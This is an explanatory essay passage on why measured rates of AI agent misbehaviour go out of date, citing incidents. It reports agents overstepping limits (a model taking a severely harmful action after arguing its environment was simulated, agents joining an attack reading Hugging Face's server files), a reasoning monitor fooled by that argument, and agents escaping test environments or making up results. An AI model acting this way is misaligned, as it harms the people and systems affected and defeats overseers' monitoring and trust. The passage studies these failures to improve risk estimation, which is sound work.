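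Anthropic also tried monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. Multiplying the two rates fails here for another reason. It assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch this model as any other, but the model's habit of explaining away evidence made it more likely to cause a breach and less likely to be caught.

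A rate of zero with the filters on would be reassuring about the whole system but would be weak evidence about the model inside it. This matters because developers sometimes remove the filters for trusted testers, as they did for AISI. One could instead count the model and its filters as a single agent, as one can with a model and its prompt. AISI would then have tested a different agent from the one the public uses, and its results would have to be interpreted even more carefully.

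Newer models may be safer, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show how often they would take such actions on a real network.

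### How estimates go out of date

AISI had been giving agents open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It says it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable. The judgment may have been correct for the earlier models, most of which perhaps lacked the skill to do much harm, but still a poor way to estimate the risk from later ones.

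The estimate can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. That software may also require a person's approval for some steps. If a company adds a tool or removes an approval step, it changes what the agent can do.

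Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. At each step towards the third tier, the organisation that deployed an agent can use fewer of the available controls. It also has less control over the conditions on which an estimate of the agent's behaviour depends. A company that runs every agent can repeat its tests whenever it changes something, but on the open internet a stranger's agent can offer the company's agent a new tool or a stolen password without the company knowing.

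In the attack on Hugging Face, only about 20% of the agents on the message board took part at first. Once one agent had shown that it could read files on the company's servers, the share rose to over 90% within a few hours. The discovery had given the other agents a capability and a reason to use it. It is unlikely that hundreds of them had lost their respect for the rules in that time. OpenAI was running all of these agents itself, so this happened in the tier where an organisation should have the most control.

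GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in only one of its 35 runs at AISI. Someone who had seen only that figure might have expected it to stay out of the Hugging Face attack, but about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. The two tests differed in the tasks they gave the model and, more importantly, in which other agents were present.

An estimate is therefore most useful when reported with the test conditions, including the tools, filters, permitted alternatives and other agents present. Testers may still overlook the condition that matters. For example, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

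Investigators can identify some of these conditions after a breach if they can experiment on the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents worked against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read the agents' stated reasons for joining, but they couldn't test whether the agents would still have joined if one belief had been different or if they had been given a permitted way out.
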